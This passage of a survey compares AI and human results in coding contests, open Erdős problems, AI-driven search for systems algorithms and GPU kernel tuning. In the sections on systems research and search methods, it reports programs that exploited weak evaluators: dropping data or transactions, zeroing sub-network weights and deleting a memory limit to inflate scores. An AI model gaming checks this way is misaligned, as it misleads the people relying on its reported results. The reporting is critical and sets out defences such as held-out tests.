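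*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Other researchers can therefore test the method, and the gains don't depend entirely on Google's models or software.

### Contests against the best programmers

Programming contests allow a more direct comparison between AI and people than records in mathematics, which give little indication of how long a person would have needed to match them. In a contest, everyone works on the same new problem for the same time. AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, invites 12 of the world's best programmers to Tokyo each year for a heuristic final, in which they write a program to find the best solution they can to a problem too large to solve exactly. The final ranking uses inputs that contestants have not seen, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026),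 so nobody can win by tuning a program to the test cases.

In the 2025 final, a model from OpenAI came second after ten hours. The winner, Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (who competes as Psyho), scored 1,812 billion points to the model's 1,655 billion, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model's score was 0.91 times that of the best human, but higher than those of the other 11 finalists.

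In December 2025, ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, took first place in a four-hour AtCoder contest with 804 human participants. The task was to plan production in a factory where some machines make apples and others make more machines. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the attempt cost about $1,300.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it and was stunned. He thought people were still better at devising the initial plan, but the agent made up for this with an overwhelming number of trials. It found an effective way, which he had not anticipated, to rearrange large parts of the plan. Winning one contest doesn't prove that ALE-Agent is consistently the best. It had previously finished between 8th and 53rd, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании*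 (2026), and its overall results would have ranked it 66th among active AtCoder users.

The 2026 heuristic final was much more one-sided, even though the organisers had chosen a problem designed to favour people. Contestants had to arrange mirrors, splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid so that the light came out at each of 100 required brightnesses, with at most 200 changes to the grid. *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, by the South Korean journalist 안, reports that OpenAI's system finished near the maximum of 50 billion points, about 7 times the best human score. A human contestant led briefly on the second day.

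The factor of 7 depends on AtCoder's scoring formula. The two finals also used different problems and scales, so the rise from 0.91 to 7 doesn't mean that AI improved almost eightfold in a year. A speed ratio is easier to interpret. Psyho told Understanding AI (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026) that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. If "a few" means three, they would need five days rather than two, a ratio of 2.5.

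AtCoder's algorithm final, held the next day, requires exact solutions. OpenAI's 2025 models had not been good enough to enter it. In 2026, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The ratio is 1.9, but it could not have been higher because 8,300 was the maximum score. Two of the five problems were not solved by any human. The system took about three hours on one problem, and nearly six hours and five wrong answers on another. It had no internet access, and OpenAI described the model as comparable to GPT-5.6. The Decoder gives no figure for the computing cost, so we can't compare it with ALE-Agent's $1,300.

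The margin was smaller at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a test of a system on the 2026 problems during the event, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The system scored 535.4 out of 600 against 498.27 for the best student, a ratio of 1.07. A perfect score would have given a ratio of only 1.20. Repeated attempts matter here too. On the previous year's problems, a smaller model in the same family scored 291 points after training, and 468 when it could generate many solutions, test them and refine the best.

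The ratios can be much higher here than for matrix multiplication, partly because the contestants had only hours or days, which left far more room to improve on their solutions.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 of those were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 of these open problems. Bloom chose them for their difficulty and mathematical interest, and included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had produced it.

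Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results from the research organisation's benchmark of 68 mathematical problems. Each AI system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the two solutions cost $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

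Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of that money went on failed attempts, and no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but it also made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved.

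The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten other results from Astra. Bloom did this for the statements that Epoch AI had translated with AI.

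By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. The share solved, 25%, is much larger than 3%, but it is not a success rate under a fixed budget. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* made the same complaint about the ten earlier results, because OpenAI had admitted to failed attempts on other major problems but had not disclosed how many.

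Astra's results on the problems it solved don't give a performance ratio, because mathematicians had solved none of them and the ratio would require dividing by zero. The human score was certain to be zero because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. If he had drawn them from all 1,217, people would have received credit for many of the 565 already solved. A set made up only of problems that people had solved and Astra had failed to solve would instead give Astra a score of zero.

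A record of no successes also doesn't show whether a problem is very difficult or just neglected. If mathematicians had made 100 serious, independent attempts at a problem and all had failed, their chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, because a 3% chance produces 100 straight failures about one time in twenty. If an AI system always solved the problem, the ratio of its success rate to theirs would then be at least about 33, with no upper limit. After only 10 failed attempts, the human chance could be as high as 26% and the ratio as low as 4. Nobody has counted how many mathematicians seriously tried each Erdős problem, so even this lower limit is unknown.

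Measuring a finite ratio would require giving AI systems and people the same time or money to work on problems new to both, including some easy enough for people to solve.

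## How much do AI-written programs improve computer systems?

Cloud providers and AI companies depend on software that assigns jobs to machines, chooses where to keep data and routes it over networks. Researchers in computer systems design the algorithms for this software. AI systems can search for better algorithms as AlphaEvolve does, because a computer can test each one on recorded or simulated workloads and measure the time or cost. Most of the human designs are only a few years old, so people have had much less time to improve them than to improve Strassen's method. The best AI-written programs range from no better than these designs to about 50% better in quality, and some run several times as fast. But many of these programs slow down or fail on inputs that weren't used in the search.

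### Ten tasks from systems research

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to problems from recent research papers. They reported programs up to 5 times as fast as the best human version and costs up to 26% lower. They called these results a lower bound because different students had produced them with few experiments on how best to set up the search.

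Two months later, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three search frameworks on ten tasks. Besides OpenEvolve, the group used GEPA, which shows the language model detailed records of how earlier programs performed, and ShinkaEvolve, which regularly summarises what has worked. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Most runs took one to eight hours and cost less than $30.

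These figures leave out the time people spent preparing the prompts and evaluators, usually a few hours to a few days. Cheng and colleagues believe that designing a solution by hand takes far longer, but they did not measure the effort in either case, so the study gives no reliable speed or cost ratio.

The table shows the best result on each task, or a range where the paper gives two figures. The last column comes from a separate comparison, in which the group ran every framework three times with each model and averaged the scores, giving six averages per task.

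| Task | Best AI result | Human baseline | Averages that beat the human design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data between clouds | No improvement | Best published design | 0 of 6 |
| Organising AI agents that write software | 47% to 53% of tasks completed, up from 40% | Simplified version of an existing system | 0 of 6 |
| Running jobs by a deadline, one region | 6% to 7% cheaper on average | Best published design | 2 of 6 |
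| Repairing faulty network measurements | 12% better repair score | Published design | 6 of 6 |
| Running jobs by a deadline, several regions | 17% cheaper | The group's extension of the one-region design | 6 of 6 |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | 19% to 21% better score | Published design | 6 of 6 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 34% to 60% better | Published design for a harder version | 6 of 6 |
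| Controlling network congestion | 49% shorter queues, similar data rate | Variant of a published design | 5 of 6, 1 tie |
| Reordering tables for a language model | 3 to 3.9 times as fast, similar quality | Best published design | 6 of 6 |
| Balancing load in a language model | 13 times as fast, same balance | Unpublished program from a leading AI company | 1 of 6, 3 ties |

Some of the gains are much larger when measured against weaker baselines. In the data-transfer task, the AI's program was 31% cheaper than sending a separate copy to every destination, but no cheaper than the published design, which sends data through intermediate points. In the one-region deadline task, the gain was 20% over a simple rule and 6% over the published design.

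In the deadline task, jobs can run on spare machines that cloud providers sell at a discount of 60% to 90% but can take back at any time. The published design keeps a job on a steady schedule and accepts every cheap machine on offer, including those that soon disappear, although each switch to a new machine takes setup time. The AI-written program records how long cheap machines have lasted and waits for a more stable one if the job has time to spare. On the most favourable workload, it saved 35% more than the published design according to one passage of the paper, and 16% more according to another.

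The transaction scheduling result should be read with more caution. A database must often make one transaction wait while another uses the same record, so the order of transactions affects the total time. The published design has to choose an order quickly, without knowing every operation beforehand. On this problem, the search only found the published design again, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the language model had seen it in training. The improvement came on an easier version, in which the scheduler knows all the transactions in advance. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published design for that version. The figures of 34% and 60% may describe much the same gain, because the score is inversely related to the total time, and a score 60% higher means about 38% less time.

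### Balancing the load in a language model

The largest ratio comes from a task in running language models. Some models contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and use only a few of them for each word. Heavily used sub-networks can overload the GPUs that hold them while other GPUs are mostly idle. A balancing program makes extra copies of the heavily used ones and assigns each copy to a GPU. It must do this again when demand changes.

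The Chinese company DeepSeek published a balancing program that sorts the copies by load and gives each in turn to the GPU with the least work. It takes 693 milliseconds, and the average GPU then has 66% of the load of the busiest one. An unpublished program from a leading AI company reaches the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds, and the best program from ShinkaEvolve reaches it in 1.51 milliseconds. ShinkaEvolve's program is about 460 times as fast as DeepSeek's but only 13 times as fast as the unpublished one.

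Most of the speed comes from a zigzag pattern. Suppose the program must place eight copies, sorted from heaviest to lightest, on four GPUs. It gives the first four to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the GPU with the heaviest copy also gets the lightest. The program doesn't need to compare the GPUs' loads, so it can calculate all the positions at the same time.

ShinkaEvolve reached this solution in several steps. It first replaced slow Python loops with operations on whole tables of numbers. When it introduced the zigzag, the balance sometimes got worse, and the large improvement came only after it applied the pattern to several stages of the algorithm. During these experiments, a language model also exploited the scoring method, getting a high balance score by giving no weight to 97% of the sub-networks. The group then required at least one copy of each sub-network.

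The factor of 13 applies to the running time of the balancing program, not to that of the language model it serves. If a service rebalanced its load once a minute, saving 18 milliseconds each time would save 0.03% of its running time. The group also measured how evenly the program spread the load in a 168-line simulator, and a real service may behave differently.

### Best runs and typical runs

Typical runs do worse than the best results suggest. Of the 60 averages in the Berkeley comparison, 38 beat the human design, 4 matched it and 18 fell short. In the data-transfer task, average costs were 10% to 52% higher than the human design's. The evolved teams of software-writing agents completed 19% to 33% of their tasks on average, against 38% for the original. Even in load balancing, ShinkaEvolve's average scores were below the human design's, although one of its programs was 13 times as fast.

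Someone who needs only one good program can run the search many times and keep the best result. At $30 a run, all 18 runs on a task would cost $540, which is little compared with paying a researcher for weeks. For that person, the best result is the more relevant number, provided the evaluator can tell which program is best.

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger averages with a different kind of search. Its system, Engram, uses a series of AI agents that form hypotheses, run experiments and study the results. Each agent leaves its code and a summary of its findings for the next, which starts with an empty memory. Over ten runs with OpenAI's o3 model, Engram's average beat the human design on five of six Berkeley tasks. On the sixth, the one-region deadline task, its programs cost about 2% more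 than the human design.

On data transfer, Engram with o3 averaged a cost of $662, compared with $626 for the published human design. With the newer GPT-5.2, it found a method that cost $622, 0.6% less than the human design. One Engram run suggests why simpler searches get stuck on this task. An agent restated the problem as a formal mathematical optimisation, and the cost rose from $772 to $1,104. A later agent kept the idea but reduced the problem to a manageable size, which brought the cost down to $644. A search that built only on its highest-scoring programs would probably have dropped the idea when the cost rose.

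Karimi and colleagues also compared Engram with a senior researcher with more than 20 years' experience, who had spent two weeks designing a rule for sending users' requests to copies of a language model. In simulation, Engram's best rule gave an average response time of 23.9 seconds, shorter than the researcher's. Engram's rule accounted for how much memory each request would need and avoided placements likely to force a GPU to discard work in progress.

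### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

Google's production systems provide a different test, because engineers there already have strong reasons to save time and storage. In its 2026 review of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's rules for reorganising stored data in Spanner, one of Google's databases, reduced write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the ratio of the data a database writes to storage to the data users asked it to save, and reorganising data increases it. If Spanner had been writing 10 bytes for each byte saved, it would now write 8. AlphaEvolve also suggested compiler changes that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%.

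The largest speed ratio concerns caches, which keep frequently used data in fast memory and need a rule for what to discard when they are full. AlphaEvolve found better rules in two days, work that had previously taken people months of concerted effort. If that effort took two months, the speed ratio would be about 30. Google DeepMind does not say exactly how long the human effort took, how many people it involved, or whether the two days included writing the evaluator.

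Google's customers reported larger gains than Google did in its own database. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, ran models of the forces between atoms about 4 times as fast. The customers' programs may have had more room for improvement. Like the gain in delivery routes, these figures are selected successes, and Google DeepMind offers AlphaEvolve to businesses.

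### Do the gains survive new inputs?

An evaluator can test a program on only some of the inputs it may receive in use. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, built a tool to find valid inputs on which an AI-written program does worse than the human program it is meant to replace. They applied it to 30 programs that two models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) wrote for five of the Berkeley tasks, using three search frameworks (OpenEvolve, Engram and AdaEvolve). AdaEvolve directs more effort to the lines of search that are making progress. According to Zhou and colleagues, its developers reported best scores 12% to 60% above human designs on four systems tasks.

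The tool, called AIChilles, first works out which inputs are valid. For example, an AI model must fit in a GPU's memory. Four AI agents then search for different kinds of failure by running the AI-written and human-written programs on the same inputs. A slow or poor result counts as a failure only if the human-written program does better, which excludes inputs that are hard for both. AIChilles also records how often each line of the program runs, which helps the agents find new failures rather than variations on old ones.

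It found 49 weaknesses, counting failures of the same kind that came from the same function as one. In 25 cases the AI-written program ran much more slowly than the human one, and in 11 it used much more memory. Another 7 were crashes or invalid results, and 6 were worse solutions. All six programs for placing AI models on GPUs had at least one weakness. Engram's programs had fewer than those from the other frameworks.

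The model-placement task shows that a program can score better than the human design and still be slower. The human design takes 45 lines of code and puts each model on the GPU under the least pressure. OpenEvolve's version compares every possible GPU with all the others before each decision. With ten times as many GPUs, the human program does about ten times the work and OpenEvolve's about a hundred times. Engram's version is 456 lines long and repeatedly tries moving and swapping models. Both AI-written versions do well on the test cases, which are small enough that the extra work makes little difference.

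One of AdaEvolve's load-balancing programs can crash because it assigns up to 20 copies of sub-networks at a time to reduce computation. With only 8 sub-networks and 288 places to fill, it tries to take 20 entries from a list of 8. Assigning copies in batches can also produce a poorer balance, because each new copy changes which sub-network most needs another.

Whether a slow program matters depends on its use. A company that plans its workload once a night could wait a few extra minutes. But a database can't spend seconds finding the best order for transactions that each take milliseconds, and a service that places models too slowly will respond to outdated demand.

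Zhou and colleagues then made AIChilles part of AdaEvolve's search, using Opus 4.6. If the tool found a weakness in a program, the search penalized the program heavily and gave the model the input that had exposed the weakness. Warnings in the prompt alone had not prevented such weaknesses.

| Task | Human score | AdaEvolve | AdaEvolve with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
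| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Reordering tables | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Data transfer (cost, lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

The gain in transaction scheduling fell from just under 50% to 3.9%, and the gain in model placement disappeared. The gain in load balancing, however, rose from 12% to 21%. The difficult inputs may have helped the model find a better program, or the increase may be due to chance.

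The reduced gains probably understate what a careful user could achieve, because the penalty applied to a weakness on any valid input, however rare. A company could, for example, use the AI's scheduler for small batches and the human one for large batches. But AIChilles made only 100 attempts to find a weakness in each program, so the programs that passed may still have some.

Zhou and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram. The developers acknowledged that when an evaluator rewards only the benchmark score, a stronger search may exploit this more aggressively and expose gaps in the evaluator. They thus attributed the problem more to the evaluator, which users of these tools have to write, than to the search method.

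Cheng and colleagues reached a similar view before AIChilles appeared. One of their data-transfer programs cut costs by 90% by failing to deliver some of the data, and a model-placement program deleted the limit on GPU memory. They recommended varied test cases, separate held-out tests and limits on which parts of the code the model may change. In their one-region deadline task, the search used only 30% of the recorded workloads and they measured the final program on the full set, so its 6% gain is better evidence than many of the larger ones.

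### Does the search method deserve the credit?

Developers often compare search methods by running each one once, or a few times, on the same tasks. Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that this can pick the wrong winner. They ran OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and a third method, EvoX, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run and the same small model, GPT-5 mini. On the data transfer task, EvoX had the worst expected score from a single run but the best from 40.

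More rounds did not always help either. AdaEvolve reached its best expected score in transaction scheduling after 40 rounds, so the money for the other 160 would have been better spent on more runs. The best split between runs and rounds varied with the method, the task and the budget, and Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict it.

The 40 runs also exposed a serious flaw in the transaction-scheduling evaluator, which checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling only one transaction in each batch of 100. OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 but left out about 45 of 300 transactions. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 and scored 4,386. This shows that a program can reach the Berkeley averages on this task, about 3,600 to 4,200, without leaving out transactions, but it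 doesn't prove that all the Berkeley programs scheduled every transaction.

EvoX's result on data transfer may be much better than anything in the Berkeley study, or it may be another mistake. Its expected best score from 40 runs was 0.00182. If the score is one divided by the cost, as Zhou and colleagues' description suggests, the cost is about $550, or 12% less than that of the published design. Oved and colleagues don't compare the score with the human result. They excluded programs that failed their validity checks, but given what happened in transaction scheduling, someone should inspect the program before treating this as a gain.

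An elaborate search may not be necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The second generates programs in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Both methods took 1 to 3 hours per problem, compared with about 10 for ShinkaEvolve.

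These were not systems tasks, and the experiment included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, both far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its instructions. In systems work, Karimi and colleagues found that how the search was organised did matter. On data transfer, a single agent averaged $902, a series of agents that passed on only their best code averaged $700, and the full version of Engram averaged $662.

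How people set up the problem can matter more than the search. On one of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider range of solutions, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also had a strong effect. ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement of circles in a square in all three runs with the advice, and in one of three without it.

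The Berkeley results also depended on such help. When progress on data transfer stopped after 8 rounds, Cheng and colleagues suggested that several destinations could share part of a route, and the score rose by 48%. In load balancing, a hint about sharing out copies in proportion to demand led the model to a method once used to divide seats in the US Congress among the states. Neither search made further progress without its hint. The performance ratios on these tasks therefore compare a researcher assisted by AI, rather than AI alone, with a researcher working without it. Newer models may need less assistance, since GPT-5.2 produced Engram's $622 solution with no hint about which method to use.

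## How close do AI-written kernels come to the hardware's limit?

A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a processor such as a GPU. Language models run the same kernels over and over, so AI companies pay specialists to make them faster. Kernels are unusual because engineers can estimate their shortest possible running time in advance, which shows how much faster they could still get. The best AI-written kernels run at between 86% and about 110% of the speed of the kernels that people have tuned most heavily. They can be several times as fast as less carefully tuned code.

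A GPU has to do arithmetic and also move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units. It can do both at once, so a kernel cannot finish before the slower of the two. The hardware bound is therefore

max(operations / arithmetic speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the minimum time an H100 GPU needs to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the size that Leiserson and colleagues used. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations. At the 16-bit precision common in AI, the chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes a second. The minimum is the larger of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds.

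Adding the two matrices instead of multiplying them would take 17 million operations but move just as much data. The bound would be 0.029 milliseconds, and faster arithmetic wouldn't help. For calculations like this, programmers save time by fusing several steps into one kernel, so the GPU doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back.

The bound is an estimate. It usually accounts for the size of the matrices but not their contents, so a kernel could legitimately beat it if, for example, most of the numbers were zero. A chip may also be unable to reach the bound because it slows down when it gets hot or draws too much power.

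### How much room is left?

KernelBench, Stanford's benchmark for AI-written kernels, compares each kernel with PyTorch, the library in which researchers write most AI models. Its three main levels contain 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete models. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for calculating hardware limits, found that a program running at the hardware's limit would be 4.3 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch on the single operations, 21.6 times as fast on the chains and 54.6 times as fast on the complete models. These figures are geometric means, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. Longer calculations probably leave more room for improvement because ordinary PyTorch runs the steps one at a time instead of fusing them.

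Speedup over PyTorch is therefore a poor measure of how good a kernel is. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup and its remaining distance from the hardware's limit. A kernel can be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times the minimum time the hardware allows.

The benchmark's 235 problems come from 124 AI models and run on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. They include calculations needed for training as well as for use, and some use the very low-precision numbers that only recent chips support. Each correct kernel receives a score of

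1 / (1 + (T − B) / (P − B))

where T is the kernel's running time, B is the hardware bound and P is the running time of a baseline program. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Suppose the bound is 50 milliseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 75 milliseconds scores 0.67, and one that takes 60 scores 0.83. No kernel could be more than twice as fast as that baseline.

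NVIDIA first ran its own AI agents on the problems, with ordinary PyTorch code as the baseline. Their median score was 0.732, so the typical kernel closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the bound. The median speedup ranged from 2.0x on single operations to 3.4x on a set of kernels from software that serves language models. NVIDIA planned to use the agents' best programs as the baseline for later entries.

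Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, entered the benchmark in April 2026 in collaboration with NVIDIA. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes a planning agent that divided the problems among other agents, which worked for three weeks on 27 GPUs. The resulting kernels were 1.38 times as fast as the optimised baseline on average, and beat it on 149 of the 235 problems. The median score of 0.56 was lower than the earlier 0.732, but the baseline was now much faster, so the result isn't worse. A score of 0.56 means that the typical kernel closed about 21% of the gap between the baseline and the hardware's limit.

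A month later, doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reported that after one day of search, the system's kernels had an average speedup of 2.24 over the optimised baseline and were faster on 90% of the problems. One kernel was 14.9 times as fast as the baseline and ran essentially at the hardware's limit. These are the company's own figures for a system it promotes as better than experts.

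AI agents produced the baseline on this benchmark, so 1.38 and 2.24 are ratios of one AI system to another. None of the three reports includes a human entry on the whole benchmark, and comparisons with human experts exist only for individual kernels.

### Against kernels that specialists tuned by hand

The most demanding comparisons involve attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 seven days to improve an attention kernel for the B200. They compared its kernel with FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source kernel, and with the one in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. Cursor also compared two of its kernels with human versions, and Google DeepMind has published results for AlphaEvolve.

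| Calculation | Compared with | AI kernel's relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (Cursor) | NVIDIA's cuBLAS library | 0.86 overall, up to 1.09 on some small cases |
| Attention (AVO) | cuDNN | Up to 1.035 |
| Attention (AVO) | FlashAttention-4 | Up to 1.105 |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini (AlphaEvolve) | Google's earlier version | 1.23 |
| FlashAttention (AlphaEvolve) | Version already optimised by a compiler | Up to 1.325 |
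| Attention while reading a prompt (Cursor) | FlashInfer library | 1.84 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention (AVO) | Flash Linear Attention library | Up to 4.1 |

As on other tasks, the ratios are smallest where people have worked on the problem longest. Attention and matrix multiplication are among the most carefully tuned calculations in computing, and NVIDIA's engineers know the chip better than anyone.

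The AVO agent tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. It improved how the kernel divided up the chip's fastest storage and how it scheduled instructions, both of which require detailed knowledge of the hardware. The final kernel performed up to 1,668 trillion operations a second. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion at this precision, so a perfect kernel could be at most about 1.35 times as fast.

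Both human kernels took months to optimise for this chip, while the agent took a week. But the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code, so comparing these times would credit it with work that people had already done. The agent's kernel also only tied with the human ones for speed on shorter texts when each word could relate to later words as well as earlier ones. Chen and colleagues measured the final kernel on the same settings the agent had tuned it for, but the improvements carried over to a variant called grouped-query attention. The agent adapted the kernel to that variant in 30 more minutes, and the result was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN's.

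AlphaEvolve improved the Gemini kernel by finding a better way to divide a large multiplication into smaller ones. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of a kernel's running time, so this kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of training. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduces the engineering time for such work from weeks to days, but gives no exact figures. The gain of up to 32.5% on FlashAttention came from editing low-level instructions that compilers normally produce and engineers rarely touch, so it doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with an expert's best effort.

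A contest for AI-written kernels at the 2026 MLSys conference drew 245 submissions across three kinds of kernel, two of them forms of attention. It ranked fully autonomous agents separately from agents that people directed. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team won one of the autonomous categories and came second in the corresponding category with human direction. No one on the team wrote or edited any kernel code, and the directions people gave were mostly single sentences about which bottleneck to attack next. These placings show that agents can do this work without a person writing code, but they don't give a performance ratio.

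The same group built VibeServe, a system that writes all the software needed to serve a language model to users. Its software only matched the standard packages on a common, heavily optimised setup, but was 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual ones. People have little reason to tune software for a setup that few customers use, but an agent may make such work cheap enough to be worthwhile.

### A speedup of 52 against a human's 4

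The largest published ratio of this kind comes from a task with no reported hardware bound. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher reaches 4× in four to eight hours, but doesn't say how many people it tested, if any.

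Mythos Preview's program is 13 times as fast as the human's (52 divided by 4), which is the ratio that matters to someone who wants to run it. The speedups can also be compared by counting doublings, a measure known as log gain. A speedup of 4 is two doublings and a speedup of 52 is about 5.7, so the model achieved about 2.9 times as much as the human. This second ratio is closer to the relative amount of optimisation work done, if each doubling takes about the same effort.

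At a constant pace, the researcher would need roughly 11 to 23 hours to reach 52. This estimate is probably too low, since the easiest improvements usually come first and a person might never find some of the later ones. But it shows that a ratio of 13 between the programs does not mean the model is 13 times as good at optimising code. The ratio also does not show how much faster the model worked, because the score ignores working time and Anthropic does not state how long Mythos Preview took.

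The speed of the starting code affects the ratio of log gains even when the final programs are the same. If the starting code had been twice as fast and the human and the model had still ended up with the same two programs, their speedups would have been 2 and 26. The model's program would still be 13 times as fast as the human's, but the ratio of log gains would rise from 2.9 to 4.7. The starting code can also limit the ratio between the programs. If it had left room for a speedup of only 10, the model's program could have been at most 2.5 times as fast as one with a speedup of 4.

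The actual starting code ran at less than 2% of the speed that turned out to be possible, so it was far from tuned. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on the starting code and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. It considers the comparisons between models, and with the human, more informative. The starting code can't easily explain why the speedup rose from 3 to 52 times in under a year, because every model started from the same code. The comparison with the human is weaker because it stops after a single working day.

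### A hiring test for performance engineers

Anthropic also has a test on which people had more time. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes an exercise that more than 1,000 job applicants have completed since early 2024. Applicants, who may use AI, speed up a program on a simulated AI chip that counts the clock cycles the program takes. They had four hours at first, and two hours after Claude Opus 4 began to beat almost all of them.

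The best human result in two hours was about 1,790 cycles, by an applicant who used Claude 4 heavily. Claude Opus 4.5 matched this in an ordinary session. In a system designed to get more out of the model, it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours, so its program was 1.13 times as fast as the applicant's. After 11.5 hours, it had improved only to 1,487 cycles. An improved version of the system later reached 1,363 cycles after many hours.

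People with unlimited time still beat Claude. Hume writes that their fastest program was substantially better than anything Claude had produced, but gives no cycle count, so the ratio is below 1 by an unknown amount. That was in early 2026, when people were competing against Opus 4.5. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so people may no longer be ahead.

The test also shows that a speedup can depend heavily on which starting program is used for comparison. The original starting program takes 147,734 cycles and a later one takes 18,532, according to documentation hosted on Mintlify. The program Opus 4.5 produced in two hours is 94 times as fast as the first and 12 times as fast as the second.

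During one attempt, Opus 4.5 stopped early because it had concluded, as most people do, that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible. Hume then told it what cycle count was achievable, and it found a trick that avoided the bottleneck. A bound calculated for one method may not apply to another that moves less data. The episode also suggests that a reliable estimate of how much improvement remains possible could help an agent get better results, because it would know when to keep looking.

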